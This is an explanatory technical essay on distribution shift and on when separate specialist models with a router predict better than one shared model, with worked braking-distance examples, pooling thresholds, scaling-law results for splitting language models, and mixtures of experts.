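# Specialist models for different operating conditions as a response to distribution shift

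## Distribution shift, context and the argument for splitting a model

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a machine-learning model was trained on and the data it receives in use. It can cause a model to fail even if the model predicted well on held-out data from the training period. Some shifts are lasting changes from past conditions. Others come from conditions that alternate, such as dry and wet roads, normal and incident traffic in a data centre, or day and night for a camera.

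The usual practice is to pool the data from all these conditions and train one shared model. The alternative is to train or adapt a separate model, called a specialist, for each condition and to add a router, a rule that chooses a specialist for each input or weights the outputs of several. The idea is old, and Turney's *The Management of Context-Sensitive Features* lists it as one of five strategies: use the context to select a specialised classifier, then apply it to the remaining features. The paper's motivating example is an oral thermometer. Sick people have higher temperatures than healthy people, but so do people who have just exercised. Among people who have just slept, a high reading is a fairly good sign of illness. If the data also include people who have just exercised, a high reading could be due to illness or exercise.

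Drenkow, Tan and colleagues (2022) make the same criticism of modern neural networks in *Context-Adaptive Deep Neural Networks via Bridge-Mode Connectivity*. They argue that developers optimise a "one-size-fits-all" model for average performance, which rewards accuracy in ordinary conditions and leaves the model's behaviour in rare ones uncertain.

### Kinds of shift

Write x for the inputs, y for the outcome to predict, and c for the context, meaning the circumstances of use that affect the data, whether or not the model observes them. Each context has its own joint distribution p(x, y | c), and the training data are a blend of these:

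p(x, y) = Σ_c p(c) · p(x, y | c)

The blend in use can differ from the training blend because the proportions p(c) have changed, or because one of the component distributions has. *Context-Aware Drift Detection* (2022) illustrates the difference with a classifier of animal photographs. A night-time batch that contains only wolves and owls differs from the training set, which also has daytime pictures, but only because the proportions have changed. An owl in a daytime batch would mean that the daytime component had changed. Splitting a model is a response to changing proportions, and it offers little when a component changes, since no specialist has trained on the new relation.

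Distribution shifts are usually classified by which part of p(x, y) changes. Covariate shift is a change in p(x) while p(y | x) stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and deployed at night. Label shift is a change in p(y) while p(x | y) stays the same. For example, stop signs are common in a city and rare on a highway, but they look the same in both places. Concept shift is a change in p(y | x). *Characterizing Concept Drift* (Webb, Hyde and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a tax reform that changes which attributes go with a compliant taxpayer.

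*Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a recent survey, sorts shifts the same way, but usage varies. Webb and colleagues define a "concept" as the whole joint distribution, so they call any change in it "concept drift" and a change in p(y | x) "class drift". Hodge and colleagues use "concept shift" only when p(x) stays the same. The kinds of shift also overlap. By Bayes' rule, p(y | x) is proportional to p(x | y) · p(y), so a label shift usually changes p(y | x) too. For example, a blurred sign that could be a stop sign or a speed limit is more likely to be a stop sign in town, where stop signs are more common.

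*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) distinguishes a change in the world from a change in how a system records the world, which cuts across the distinctions above. Hodge and colleagues list, among the causes of covariate shift, a software module that works in Celsius while the rest of the system assumes Fahrenheit. Relative to the recorded number, this looks more like concept shift, because a reading of 20 now corresponds to quite different weather. Either way, the remedy is to repair the module rather than build a specialist for the faulty readings.

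### Braking on dry and wet roads

Suppose a car brakes from v = 20 m/s on a level road. Its braking distance is v²/(2μg), where μ is the coefficient of friction between tyre and road and g is gravitational acceleration, 9.81 m/s². The car stops in 29.1 m on a dry road, where μ = 0.7, and in 51.0 m on a wet road, where μ = 0.4. The recorded distances include measurement noise with a standard deviation of 6 m around these values, and 80% of the recorded stops happen on dry roads.

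A shared model trained on all the stops to minimise squared error, with speed as its only input, can at best learn the average stopping distance at each speed. At 20 m/s that is 0.8 × 29.1 + 0.2 × 51.0 = 33.5 m, which is 4.4 m too long for a dry road and 17.5 m too short for a wet one. About 99.8% of the recorded wet stops will exceed it. The prediction would be right for a road with a friction coefficient of about 0.61, but there is no such road in the data. A larger network or ten times as many stops would give the same answer.

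Suppose next that a rainy season raises the share of wet stops from 20% to 60%. The best prediction from speed alone rises to 42.2 m. The speeds are as before, so p(x) is unchanged while p(y | x) has moved, which makes this concept shift by definition. Yet the physics is the same as it was. In symbols,

p(y | x) = Σ_c p(c | x) · p(y | x, c)

and only the weights p(c | x) have changed. Once friction is an input, the single function v²/(2μg) covers both conditions, before the rains and after, and what remains is a covariate shift: low values of μ turn up more often.

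Srivastava, Hashimoto and Liang (2020) show in *Robustness to Spurious Correlations via Human Annotations* that an unmeasured variable c can change p(y | x) between training and use even if p(y | x, c) stays fixed. In their example, a model trained on the general population learns that obesity predicts heart disease. It is then used in a rehabilitation centre full of smokers, who are often underweight but still have a high risk of heart disease. Similarly, *Learning When the Concept Shifts* (2024) shows that the best linear model depends on the environment if a hidden environmental variable influences both the inputs and the outcome.

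A model fitted to pooled data can get the direction of a relationship wrong, not just learn a biased average. Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) point out in *When Shift Happens* that a hidden variable affecting both x and y can produce covariate, label and concept shift at once. In their illustrative regression, the outcome rises with the input inside every environment, but a model fitted to the pooled data learns that it falls. Methods designed to generalise across environments made a similar mistake.

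In *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) used census data from West Virginia to train a model to predict who is employed, leaving educational attainment out of the inputs. The model reached 70% accuracy there and 61% in Maryland, where people tend to be better educated. With education added, a new model trained on West Virginia reached 70% in Maryland. Because Cai and colleagues left education out deliberately, the experiment is evidence that a missing variable can do this much harm, but it doesn't show how often that happens. Tabular data about people is a likely place to find the problem. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) attributes the prevalence of shifts in p(y | x) in tabular data to missing variables and hidden confounders, whereas in computer vision human labels are consistent across images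 and mostly the inputs change.

Any concept shift can formally be treated as a missing variable by counting the date or the law in force as part of the context. This does not help with the tax reform, because no training example carries the value "new law", so a model with that input has no basis for its prediction. Srivastava and colleagues concede that their definition of c does not guarantee that a suitable variable exists or that anyone can find it. The braking case is easier, since friction is a physical quantity and both of its values occur in the training data. Even then, knowing the missing variable does not settle whether to split the model. A car with a friction sensor could use the reading to choose between a dry-road and a wet-road specialist, or feed it to a single model as one more input, which is the rival proposal.

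### Context, domain and regime

The word "context" has no settled meaning in this literature. Groh (2022), in *Identifying the Context Shift between Test Benchmarks and Production Data*, proposed the term "context shift" for "semantically meaningful changes in the underlying data generation process". He wanted to draw attention to causes that someone who knows the field could identify, whereas the older term "dataset shift" means only that benchmark and production data differ. Others have since used similar terms differently. In *ContextShift* (2026), a benchmark for object detectors, context is the fit between an object and its background. Hodge and colleagues describe a "contextual shift" when a self-driving car takes a tunnel under a river because the bridge is closed. Drenkow and colleagues use "context" in three senses: which mistakes are serious, how badly noise has corrupted an image,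 and which distribution the data come from. Only the last of these corresponds to c.

Groh's term therefore adds little to "distribution shift" and a named context. It also requires semantic meaning, which splitting a model does not, since a cluster of inputs that nobody can name may still warrant its own predictor.

Turney's *The Identification of Context-Sensitive Features* uses a much stricter definition, in which a contextual feature gives information about the outcome only in combination with other features. A speaker's accent, for example, doesn't indicate which vowel was spoken, but it helps in interpreting the sound spectrum. Friction doesn't meet this definition, because a wet road lengthens the expected stopping distance even when the speed is unknown. Both accent and friction count as context under the broader definition, which covers any circumstances of use that affect the data.

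A domain is a body of data with a common origin, such as one hospital, one state or one camera. Reddy and colleagues call these environments. Domains usually have names, because someone went there to collect the data, but they need not coincide with contexts. Maryland, for example, has both dry and wet roads. Safety engineers instead use "operational design domain" to mean the range of conditions in which a system's developers claim it is safe.

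An operating regime, or regime, is a set of contexts similar enough for one predictor to serve them all. Similarity is judged by the predictor's error rather than by how the inputs look. Day and night photographs look very different, but one network may serve both if the correct label depends on the picture in the same way. Stops from 20 m/s on a dry road and on a wet road have identical inputs but need different predictions.

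### Two hard cases

The definition works best when contexts form distinct groups, which they don't at dusk. Drenkow and colleagues allow for this by letting c take any value from 0 to 1, with a distribution that can vary smoothly with c. A drying road also changes gradually. Halfway between wet and dry, at μ = 0.55, the car stops in 37.1 m. The dry-road specialist underestimates this distance by 8 m, and the wet-road specialist overestimates it by 14 m.

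The number of regimes between μ = 0.4 and μ = 0.7 depends on how much error is acceptable. The true distances span about 22 m. If a prediction may be off by 11 m, one predictor placed in the middle covers the whole range. A tolerance of 6 m requires two predictors, and 3 m requires four. What counts as a regime therefore depends on the tolerance, which has to come from the purpose of the prediction. Where contexts form a continuum, the boundaries between regimes are to some extent arbitrary.

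A changeable day in April is easier, because the road is always either wet or dry and one of the two specialists is always right for it. The road alternates between the two states, with the dry spells growing longer, although its average condition might look much like that of a slowly drying road. Webb and colleagues call this pattern probabilistic drift and distinguish it from incremental drift, the steady movement from one state to another.

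The other hard case is a condition that occurs once. A lorry spills diesel on a bend, the friction coefficient drops to 0.2 for an afternoon, and a car braking from 20 m/s needs 102 m to stop. This is a small regime by the definition, but it gives no reason to train a specialist, because a crew will clean the road before anyone has recorded enough stops, and the specialist would then have no further use. Webb and colleagues call very short episodes like this "blip drift" and report a debate about whether a learning system should respond to them at all, since a model that adjusts to a blip may lose accuracy afterwards if it cannot restore its earlier version.

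It seems best to make recurrence a premise of the argument for splitting a model rather than part of the definition. Recurrence also needs a tolerance, because Webb and colleagues' formal condition for a recurring concept is zero distance between the earlier and later distributions, and no two wet days would meet it.

### The argument in five premises

The case for replacing a shared model with specialists and a router rests on these claims:

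1. Deployment data come from a limited number of recurring conditions.
2. The best predictor differs between those conditions by more than a shared model can absorb.
3. Each condition supplies enough training data.
4. The router can recognise the condition in force in time.
5. The gain from right choices outweighs the loss from wrong ones and from conditions that no specialist fits.

The braking example fits the claim about recurring conditions because it was designed with exactly two conditions, both of which recur. Real driving also involves snow, gravel, worn tyres and occasional diesel spills, and each combination treated separately adds another condition to the list.

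Premise 2 depends heavily on what a single model can absorb. Under pure covariate shift, where only the mix of inputs changes, there is nothing to absorb because the optimal classifier for the training distribution remains optimal, as Srivastava and colleagues note. A shared model then loses accuracy only because its capacity or data is limited. Under concept shift, the loss depends on which inputs the model receives. The speed-only model cannot absorb the difference between wet and dry, but a model that also receives friction can. Reddy and colleagues prove that good generalisation under shifts in a hidden confounder requires relationships specific to each environment. Separate models are not always needed to capture these relationships. In their illustration, they recovered the correct trend with a single regression by adding summary statistics of each environment to its inputs. Drenkow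 and colleagues provide little direct evidence for specialists. They trained a continuous family of image classifiers indexed by context and found only small gains over an ordinary model, which they attributed to the classifiers being too similar.

Splitting a model also divides the training data. Out of 1,000 recorded stops, the wet-road specialist gets 200, and a specialist for a condition that accounts for 1% of driving gets ten. Ten noisy stops are enough to estimate a single average to within about 2 m, which would be accurate enough here, but training a network with millions of parameters takes far more.

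Recognizing the context is a separate problem from making predictions within it. The router can't infer the state of the road from the car's speed, so it needs another source, perhaps the wipers or a thermometer. *Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors* (2023) allows for contexts that are a fixed function of the data and for contexts whose relation to the data is probabilistic and unknown. Turney adds that people often fail to record the context because they take it for granted. Some contexts may be impossible to identify, however good the router is.

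Routing errors matter because a specialist is fitted to one condition and doesn't compromise between conditions as the shared model does. On a wet road, the shared model's prediction of 33.5 m is 17.5 m too short. If the router sends the same stop to the dry-road specialist, the prediction is 29.1 m, almost 22 m too short.

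## When separate models predict better than one shared model

A specialist avoids the compromise that a shared model makes between regimes, but it learns from fewer examples. Whether it predicts better depends on how far the regimes differ (premise 2) and how much data each one supplies (premise 3). We assume for now that the system always knows which regime it is in, to keep these questions separate from the problem of recognising the regime.

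### A threshold for two regimes

The simplest case is estimating a single average in each of two regimes. Suppose the true averages differ by δ, and each observation has variance σ² around its regime's average. One regime has n₁ examples and the other has n₂. The separate estimate for each regime is the mean of its own examples, with an expected squared error of σ²/n₁ for the first and σ²/n₂ for the second.

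The shared estimate is the mean of all n₁ + n₂ examples. It has a smaller variance, σ²/(n₁ + n₂), but it is biased, because the other regime's examples pull it away from the right answer by δ·n₂/(n₁ + n₂) on average. Its expected squared error in the first regime is therefore

σ²/(n₁ + n₂) + δ²·n₂²/(n₁ + n₂)²

The separate estimate is better when σ²/n₁ is smaller than this. Rearranging gives

δ² > σ²(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

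Swapping the two regimes does not change the condition, so separate estimates are more accurate in both regimes or in neither. The right-hand side is the variance of the difference between the two sample means. Separate estimates are therefore more accurate when the true gap between the regime means is larger than the standard error of the estimated gap.

For stops from 20 m/s on dry and wet roads, δ is 21.8 m and σ is 6 m. With one stop on each surface, the left side of the condition is about 477 and the right side is 72, so separate estimates are already justified. If braking distances on two kinds of dry asphalt differ by only 1.5 m, the condition with n stops on each is 2.25 > 72/n, which requires more than 32 stops on each. Even with unlimited stops on the first kind of asphalt, separate estimates require more than 16 on the second.

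Under this rule, the rarer a condition is, the larger the gap must be to justify separate estimates. If 1,000 recorded stops divide into 800 and 200, separate estimates are better for any gap above about half a metre, but if they divide into 990 and 10, the gap has to exceed 1.9 m.

Real models estimate more than one number. For linear regressions with p coefficients, fitted to similar inputs in both regimes, the right-hand side grows by a factor of roughly p, and δ² becomes the average squared gap between the two regimes' true predictions. With 100 coefficients, separate models would need more than 3,200 stops on each kind of asphalt to predict better than a shared one. Neural networks don't follow this formula exactly, but the same trade-off applies.

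In practice, δ is unknown. The squared gap between the two sample means overestimates δ² on average, by exactly the threshold on the right-hand side of the rule. An analyst who plugs the measured gap into the rule will therefore choose separate models too often, and should either require a squared gap of twice the threshold or compare the separate and shared models on held-out data.

### Partial pooling

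The choice need not be all or nothing. Partial pooling moves each regime's own estimate some of the way towards the others. With two regimes, suppose the estimate for the first moves a fraction w of the way towards the mean of the second. Its expected squared error is

(1 − w)²·σ²/n₁ + w²·(σ²/n₂ + δ²)

which is smallest at

w = (σ²/n₁) / (σ²/n₁ + σ²/n₂ + δ²)

If the regimes are identical, this fraction gives the pooled mean. As the gap grows, w shrinks towards zero and the estimates become separate. Between these cases, partial pooling with the right w has a lower expected error than either separate or shared estimates. Its advantage is clearest near the threshold. With 32 stops on each kind of asphalt, separate and shared estimates both have an expected squared error of 1.125 m², and moving each mean a quarter of the way towards the other lowers it to 0.84 m². With one dry and one wet stop,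 the best w is only 0.07 and lowers the error only slightly, from 36 m² to about 34 m².

The formula again requires a value for δ. With dozens of regimes, an analyst can estimate a typical gap from how much the regimes' averages vary beyond what noise would produce. If there are only two regimes, the analyst has just one measured gap, and it may be mostly noise.

Neural networks can also pool data partially by sharing most of their parameters across regimes and keeping a few for each, or by training on all the data first and then continuing on one regime's data.

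### Harm from another regime's data

In the two-regime example, extra data from the wrong regime can make the shared estimate worse. If the pool contains ten wet stops and ten dry stops, the shared estimate is typically off by 11 m on a wet road. With ten wet stops and 990 dry stops, it is off by almost 22 m. Machine-learning researchers call it negative transfer when training on one task or regime lowers accuracy on another.

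In *Generalization vs Specialization under Concept Shift*, Nguyen, Schwab and Ngampruetikorn (2024) derived an exact condition for such harm in ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients. All their training examples come from one linear relation with coefficients β, and all test examples come from another with coefficients β̃. They describe the shift by κ, the length of β̃ divided by the length of β, and θ, the angle between the two. They let the number of examples and the number of features grow together in a fixed ratio, and set the penalty to the value that would be best without any shift.

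If the features are uncorrelated and equally variable, the error moves in only one direction as training data increase. It is then enough to compare the extremes. A model without data predicts zero, and its squared error is κ²‖β‖². A model with unlimited data has learned β perfectly, and its squared error is

‖β − β̃‖² = (1 − 2κ cos θ + κ²)‖β‖²

So more data help if κ cos θ > 1/2 and hurt if κ cos θ < 1/2. At exactly 1/2, the amount of data makes no difference. If the coefficients change direction but not length, the critical angle is 60 degrees. Noise in the training data affects how quickly the error changes but not the threshold.

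The comparison of extremes also applies to braking distances, which are proportional to v² with a coefficient of 1/(2μg). Because this single coefficient is always positive, cos θ = 1. Going from dry-road data to a wet road, κ is 1.75, and going from wet to dry it is 0.57. In both directions, a model trained on the other surface has a smaller error than a prediction of zero. A model trained only on stops on the diesel spill, where μ = 0.2, does worse than that on a dry road. It predicts 102 m, which is 73 m too long, whereas a prediction of zero would be 29 m too short.

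Data from another regime can be worth leaving out long before they cross the threshold of Nguyen and colleagues, which marks only where data become worse than none. The usual alternative is a few examples from the right regime, and a single dry stop predicts other dry stops with a typical error of 6 m, which is smaller than the error from any number of wet stops.

When features have unequal variance, the effect of more data can reverse as the data set grows, because a model learns the high-variance features first. If a strong shift affects only the low-variance features, the error falls at first and rises once the model has enough data to learn them. If the shift affects the high-variance features, the error can rise first and then fall. Nguyen and colleagues found similar behaviour in transformers that perform linear regression from examples in their input, where too many examples became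 harmful under a strong shift. Their experiments on two small image data sets, MNIST and FashionMNIST, suggest similar behaviour in classification.

### Limited capacity

A shared model can predict worse than separate models when its inputs leave out the regime. It can also do worse when it is too small to learn everything, even if each input shows which regime it belongs to. Seto, Ablin and colleagues at Apple (2026) demonstrated this with artificial phone books in *Optimal Splitting of Language Models from Mixtures to Specialized Domains*, the most detailed recent case for splitting a model.

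The researchers trained a transformer with 12.9 million parameters to memorise two phone books. Each book had 80,000 random entries, each with a six-letter name and a 22-digit number. They trained one model on both books for part of the training budget, then made two copies and continued training one copy on each book. They varied the length of the shared phase and the number of entries the books had in common.

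With 100% overlap, the two books were identical, so a longer shared phase was always better. With 50% or no overlap, and a budget of 100,000 steps, average accuracy peaked when the shared phase took 20 to 40% of the compute, then fell towards zero as that phase grew longer. The two books together contain 120,000 different entries at 50% overlap and 160,000 at none, more than the single model could memorise accurately. With twice the budget, splitting early also gave perfect recall.

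Results on ordinary text depend on overlap in a similar way. The researchers trained language models with 1.3 billion parameters on pairs of text clusters, using about 90 billion tokens (words or parts of words) per pair. As the share of training spent on both clusters together increased, the loss mostly rose for the most distant pair and for a pair at the median distance, but it fell for the closest pair.

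### When to split a language model

For their main experiments, Seto and colleagues grouped the documents in a large collection of web text into 16 clusters by similarity of meaning. They first trained one model on D tokens from the whole collection. They then made K = 16 copies of it and trained each copy on D′ tokens from its own cluster, for a total of D + K·D′ training tokens. This is a form of partial pooling, in which the specialists share the first part of their training.

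To see when splitting becomes worthwhile, suppose there is a small additional budget of ε tokens. Spending it on the shared model changes the loss, summed over the clusters, by ε·∂L/∂D. Spending it on specialists gives each of them only ε/K tokens and changes the loss by (ε/K)·∂L/∂D′. The two are equal when

K·∂L/∂D = ∂L/∂D′

with both derivatives taken at D′ = 0. Both are negative, since training lowers the loss. With 16 clusters, a token from a cluster's own text therefore has to be at least 16 times as useful to that cluster as a token of general text. With two clusters it only has to be twice as useful, which may help to explain why the distant pairs did best when training split almost at once.

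Shared training has diminishing returns, so the condition is eventually met, later for larger models. That point isn't necessarily the best time to split. With a larger total budget, the best time to split comes later, although shared training takes up a smaller fraction of the budget.

Finding the best moment requires predicting the loss for different combinations of D and D′. The researchers fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts loss from model size and training data. With N as the number of parameters, it has the form

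L(N, D, D′) = E₀ + E_Δ + A/(D′^a₁ + r·D^a₂) + B/N^b

E_Δ = E_p / [(1 + (N/N_s)^g₁)·(1 + (D′/D_s)^g₂)]

where all symbols other than L, N, D and D′ (and E_Δ, which the second line defines) are fitted constants. The term with A covers the benefit of data, both specialised and general. E_Δ represents limited capacity. A model that trains only on general text keeps this excess loss however long it trains, and the excess shrinks only with a larger model or with specialised data. The researchers required the formula to have this property in advance, so its presence isn't an independent finding. The formula does predict well. After fitting it to models with up to 1.3 billion parameters, they predicted the loss of models with 2.7 billion to within 0.012 on average.

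Specialists trained from scratch were much worse than a shared model at 1.3 billion parameters and total budgets of 120, 240 or 360 billion tokens. Premise 3 fails here, because a budget of 240 billion tokens leaves each of the 16 specialists with 15 billion. Specialists split from a shared model after about 40 billion tokens roughly matched the fully shared model, and those split near the predicted optimum beat it. With a much smaller model of 125 million parameters, trained on up to 200 billion tokens, however, even specialists trained from scratch overtook the shared model at the larger budgets. A small model reaches the limit of its capacity sooner, after which more training on the mixture helps it little.

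The largest comparison used 720 billion tokens. The shared 1.3-billion-parameter model was trained on the full collection throughout, while the specialists had only the first 340 billion tokens of training in common. Seto and colleagues tested both on five domains from the Pile, a separate text collection, and sent each domain to the specialist that the router chose most often for it. They measured perplexity, which rises with the average loss per token, so lower is better.

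| Domain | Shared model | Specialist | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArXiv | 11.01 | 9.92 | 9.9% |
| DM Math | 8.14 | 7.81 | 4.1% |
| FreeLaw | 5.76 | 4.85 | 15.8% |
| GitHub | 3.74 | 3.42 | 8.6% |
| PubMed Central | 7.90 | 7.25 | 8.2% |

The mean relative gain was 9.33%. Legal text gained most and mathematical exercises least.

On eight question-answering benchmarks, the gain in average accuracy was smaller, about 2 percentage points at 1.3 billion parameters and 1.5 points at 2.7 billion. The gain also varied by benchmark. At the larger size, accuracy on the harder of two sets of school science questions rose from 40.7% to 45.8%, while accuracy on a test of pronoun resolution fell slightly. A router chose a specialist for each question based on its text, so these results include the effect of routing mistakes.

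The comparisons matched training compute and active parameters (those used for any one prediction), but not total stored parameters. Sixteen specialists with 1.3 billion parameters each take up as much storage as one model with about 21 billion. The 2.7-billion-parameter specialists also beat a shared model with 6.7 billion by 0.6 points, but together they have 43 billion. The results therefore favour splitting when compute for training and prediction is limited and storage is plentiful. They don't show that specialists beat one model of the same total size.

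Storing fewer specialists loses part of the gain. Average accuracy fell by around one point when the researchers kept only two of the 16, chosen separately for each question-answering task, and by up to three points when they chose the two to suit a single broad benchmark.

They also applied the method to a mixture of experts with 3.8 billion parameters, 0.7 billion of them active for each token. Splitting lowered perplexity in all 16 clusters, but by only 2.2% on average, and one cluster accounted for about two-fifths of the total improvement. Some of the benefit of splitting may come from extra capacity, which a mixture of experts already provides, but the models and budgets differ too much for a direct comparison.

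Specialist models can also be used mainly to improve efficiency. *Dynamic Model Specialization for Efficient Inference, Training and Supervision* (2021), a doctoral thesis from Carnegie Mellon University, argues that a set of highly specialised models can often make prediction, training and labelling more efficient than one general model can. One of its examples is a compact video model that keeps adapting to the current scene, so it needs only enough capacity for what the camera is showing.

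### Where pooling wins

In the best direct test on driving in bad weather, the shared model did better than the specialists, even though this seems a natural case for specialists. In *ACDC*, Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2021) present 4,006 street images divided almost equally between fog, night, rain and snow. The task is to assign every pixel to a class such as road, car or pedestrian, and the score is the overlap between predicted and true regions, averaged over 19 classes. For each of four network designs, they trained one specialist per condition on 400 images and one shared model on all 1,600. In the overall test, the correct specialist handled each image, so routing errors could not affect the result.

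The shared model still scored higher than the specialists with every design. With RefineNet, it scored 65.3 and the specialists 62.8. The scores were 55.3 and 54.9 with DeepLabv2, 70.0 and 69.6 with DeepLabv3+, and 75.0 and 70.9 with HRNet. On individual conditions, a specialist scored higher in only two of 16 comparisons, by 0.1 points at night and by 0.9 in snow.

Sakaridis and colleagues suggest that the networks have enough capacity to learn useful features for all four conditions at once. The amount of data explains the result equally well, because each specialist trained on a quarter of the images. The experiment didn't test specialists with 1,600 images each, but it does show which approach works better with the images available. The conditions are also visible in the images, so the shared network receives the context that the speed-only braking model lacks.

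Another result from the same work reduces the doubt about whether one model has enough capacity for different conditions. Sakaridis and colleagues trained HRNet jointly on the bad-weather images and on Cityscapes, a data set of street scenes in normal conditions. The joint model scored slightly higher on Cityscapes than a model trained on Cityscapes alone (81.2 compared with 80.4), and almost the same on the bad-weather images as a model trained only on those (74.8 compared with 75.0).

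Beery, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *The Auto Arborist Dataset*, collected images of 2.6 million street trees in 23 North American cities and trained networks to identify 344 genera. They measured average recall, which is the share of trees identified correctly in each genus, averaged over genera. Training on all cities in the same region improved it by an average of 18.3% compared with training on a single city, and training on the full data set improved it by 21.3%. For some cities, the regional model did as well as the full model or slightly better.

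Models trained on a single city do badly partly because the city's data lack many genera, which the models therefore cannot learn to recognise. Most of the benefit of pooling came at the regional level, where the cities share more genera. The supplement to *The Auto Arborist Dataset* (2022) reports more generally that training data are much more useful when their distribution resembles that of the test data. In the two-regime rule, δ accounts for this effect.

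For the best system in that work, Beery and colleagues trained the image networks on all cities but gave each region its own weights for combining street-level and aerial pictures, one weight per genus. Average recall was 49.96%, compared with 49.23% when all regions used the same weights. This small improvement required only 344 regional weights, and there was easily enough data to fit them, whereas a separate network for each region would have had much less training data. Beery and colleagues suspect that the regional weights matter because aerial images vary between regions in quality and availability.

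Forecasting research gives a theoretical reason to expect pooling to do well. *Principles and Algorithms for Forecasting Groups of Time Series* (Montero-Manso and Hyndman, 2020) compares a separate model for each series, such as the weekly sales of each product in a shop, with one model for all of them. It proves that a single function can reproduce any set of separate forecasts if it receives the full history of each series. Different series are different inputs, so the function can treat each one differently. The proof fails for regression in general, where identical inputs may require different outputs, as with two stops from 20 m/s on different roads.

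A shared forecasting model that uses only recent values can have the same problem, because two series may look alike over the last few weeks but differ before that. The shared model may therefore need a longer memory than the separate models.

Montero-Manso and Hyndman then ask how complex the shared model may be before overfitting cancels its advantage. For S independent series with N effective observations each, and errors scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the following bound holds with probability at least 1 − ε:

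E_out < E_in + √[(log C + log(2/ε)) / (2NS)]

E_in is the average error on the training data, E_out is the expected error on new data, and C is the number of possible models the method chooses from. If the method chooses each of 100 separate models from three functions, C is 3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷. It could choose a single shared model from that many functions before the shared model's bound became worse. Similarly, 100 separate models that each use the last three periods have the same complexity as one shared model that uses the last 300. Montero-Manso and Hyndman acknowledge that a better bound doesn't guarantee better forecasts. In their experiments on standard benchmarks, though, even simple shared linear models forecast competitively with far fewer parameters in total.

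In the same theory, splitting is a matter of degree, since one can divide the series into any number of groups and fit one model to each. Even random groups, which don't correspond to regimes, can help if the collection is so large that the shared model cannot fit its own training data. An improvement after splitting therefore doesn't prove that the groups behave differently, because the shared model may have been too small.

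### Which regimes gain

In the two-regime rule, separate estimates predict better than a shared one in both regimes or in neither. That symmetry depends on equal noise and a single average to estimate, and it breaks down with more complicated models and several groups. Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun (2022), in *When Personalization Harms Performance*, tested this on six clinical data sets, with groups defined by age and sex or by age and HIV status. Each patient's group is known, as the regime is here, although these groups don't come and go as operating conditions do. One of their methods trained a separate model for each group, which they compared with a generic model that didn't receive the group.

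With logistic regression, separate models lowered the overall error rate on five of the six data sets but raised it for some groups. The sleep apnoea data covered 1,152 people in six groups, the smallest with 48 members, and had 26 input features. Error fell by 7.0 percentage points overall and by 21.7 in the group that benefited most, but rose by 7.8 in another group. In a data set of 7,797 intensive-care patients, overall error fell by only 0.4 points, while one group's error rose by 23.3. Separate models came closest to helping every group in a data set of 5,289 patients, where error fell by 2.2 points overall and rose by less than 0.1 in the worst-off group. In the largest data set, with 25,366 patients, error fell by 3.2 points overall and rose by 0.6 in the worst-off group.

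More data usually help a specialist, but even a large data set can have too few examples from one group. Suriyakumar and colleagues derive a bound on how many examples a group needs before an improvement seen in training is likely to hold for new patients. Apart from a logarithmic factor, this number grows with the inverse square of the improvement. The same is true of the two-regime rule, where halving δ quadruples the number of examples required.

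Their remedy is to choose, for each group, among the generic model, a single model that receives the group as an input, and the group's own model. For regimes, this would mean using a specialist only where it beats the shared model on held-out data. In a study of 2,066 patients with acute kidney injury, predictions for black women were best with their own model, while predictions for white men were best with a single model that received sex and race. The test sample had only about 410 patients across six groups, so the estimates for individual groups are rough. Rare regimes pose the same problem, because they provide little data for training a specialist or checking whether it helps.

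## Mixtures of experts trained with a gate

The comparisons so far require data already sorted into regimes, whether by weather, patient group or cluster, but often nobody has sorted it. A mixture of experts trains the specialists, called experts, together with the rule that weights them, called a gate, so it learns how to divide the data during training.

In *Lecture 15* of an introductory course on neural networks, Hinton recommends using several models of intermediate complexity when the relation between input and output differs across regimes in a data set. He distinguishes dividing the data by input alone from dividing them by the relation between input and output. For example, if the input is speed and the output is stopping distance, stops from 20 m/s in wet and dry conditions all have the same input, so only the relation between speed and distance can separate them.

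### A loss that separates the experts

The method dates from 1991, when Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues published *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts*. The output of a mixture is a weighted sum of the experts' predictions,

ŷ(x) = Σₖ gₖ(x)·fₖ(x)

where fₖ(x) is the prediction of expert k and gₖ(x) is the weight the gate gives it. The gate computes a score sₖ for each expert from the input and converts the scores into weights with gₖ = exp(sₖ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ). The weights are therefore positive and add up to 1.

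Earlier systems minimised the squared error of the weighted sum, (y − Σₖ gₖfₖ)², and tended to use many experts for every case because this loss depends only on the blend. Suppose the gate receives only the speed and gives two experts weights of 0.8 and 0.2 for every stop from 20 m/s. The best blend is 33.5 m, which the experts can produce by predicting 29.1 and 51.0 m, 33.5 m each, or 20 and 87.4 m. Each expert learns to correct the error the others leave, so a change in one changes the target for the others.

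Jacobs and colleagues considered using each expert's own error instead, Σₖ gₖ(y − fₖ)², as if the gate drew one expert at random and that expert had to predict the whole outcome. They got better results with

L = −log Σₖ gₖ·exp(−(y − fₖ)²/(2σ²))

Up to a constant, this is the negative log-probability of the outcome if the gate picks expert k with probability gₖ and the outcome then scatters around fₖ with standard deviation σ. Jacobs and colleagues fixed σ at 1. Jacobs's handout *Mixtures-of-Experts* (2008) gives each expert its own σ and estimates it from the data.

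For braking distances, the choice of loss determines whether the experts separate. A gate that receives only the speed gives every stop from 20 m/s the same weights. If the loss is each expert's own squared error, both experts do best by predicting the overall average of 33.5 m. With the logarithmic loss and enough stops, the best fit puts one expert at 29.1 m and the other at 51.0 m, because that pair reproduces the two peaks in the recorded distances.

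### Responsibilities and expectation-maximisation

The logarithmic loss divides each training example between the experts according to how well each one predicts it. The share of expert k is called its responsibility:

hₖ = gₖ·exp(−(y − fₖ)²/(2σ²)) / Σⱼ gⱼ·exp(−(y − fⱼ)²/(2σ²))

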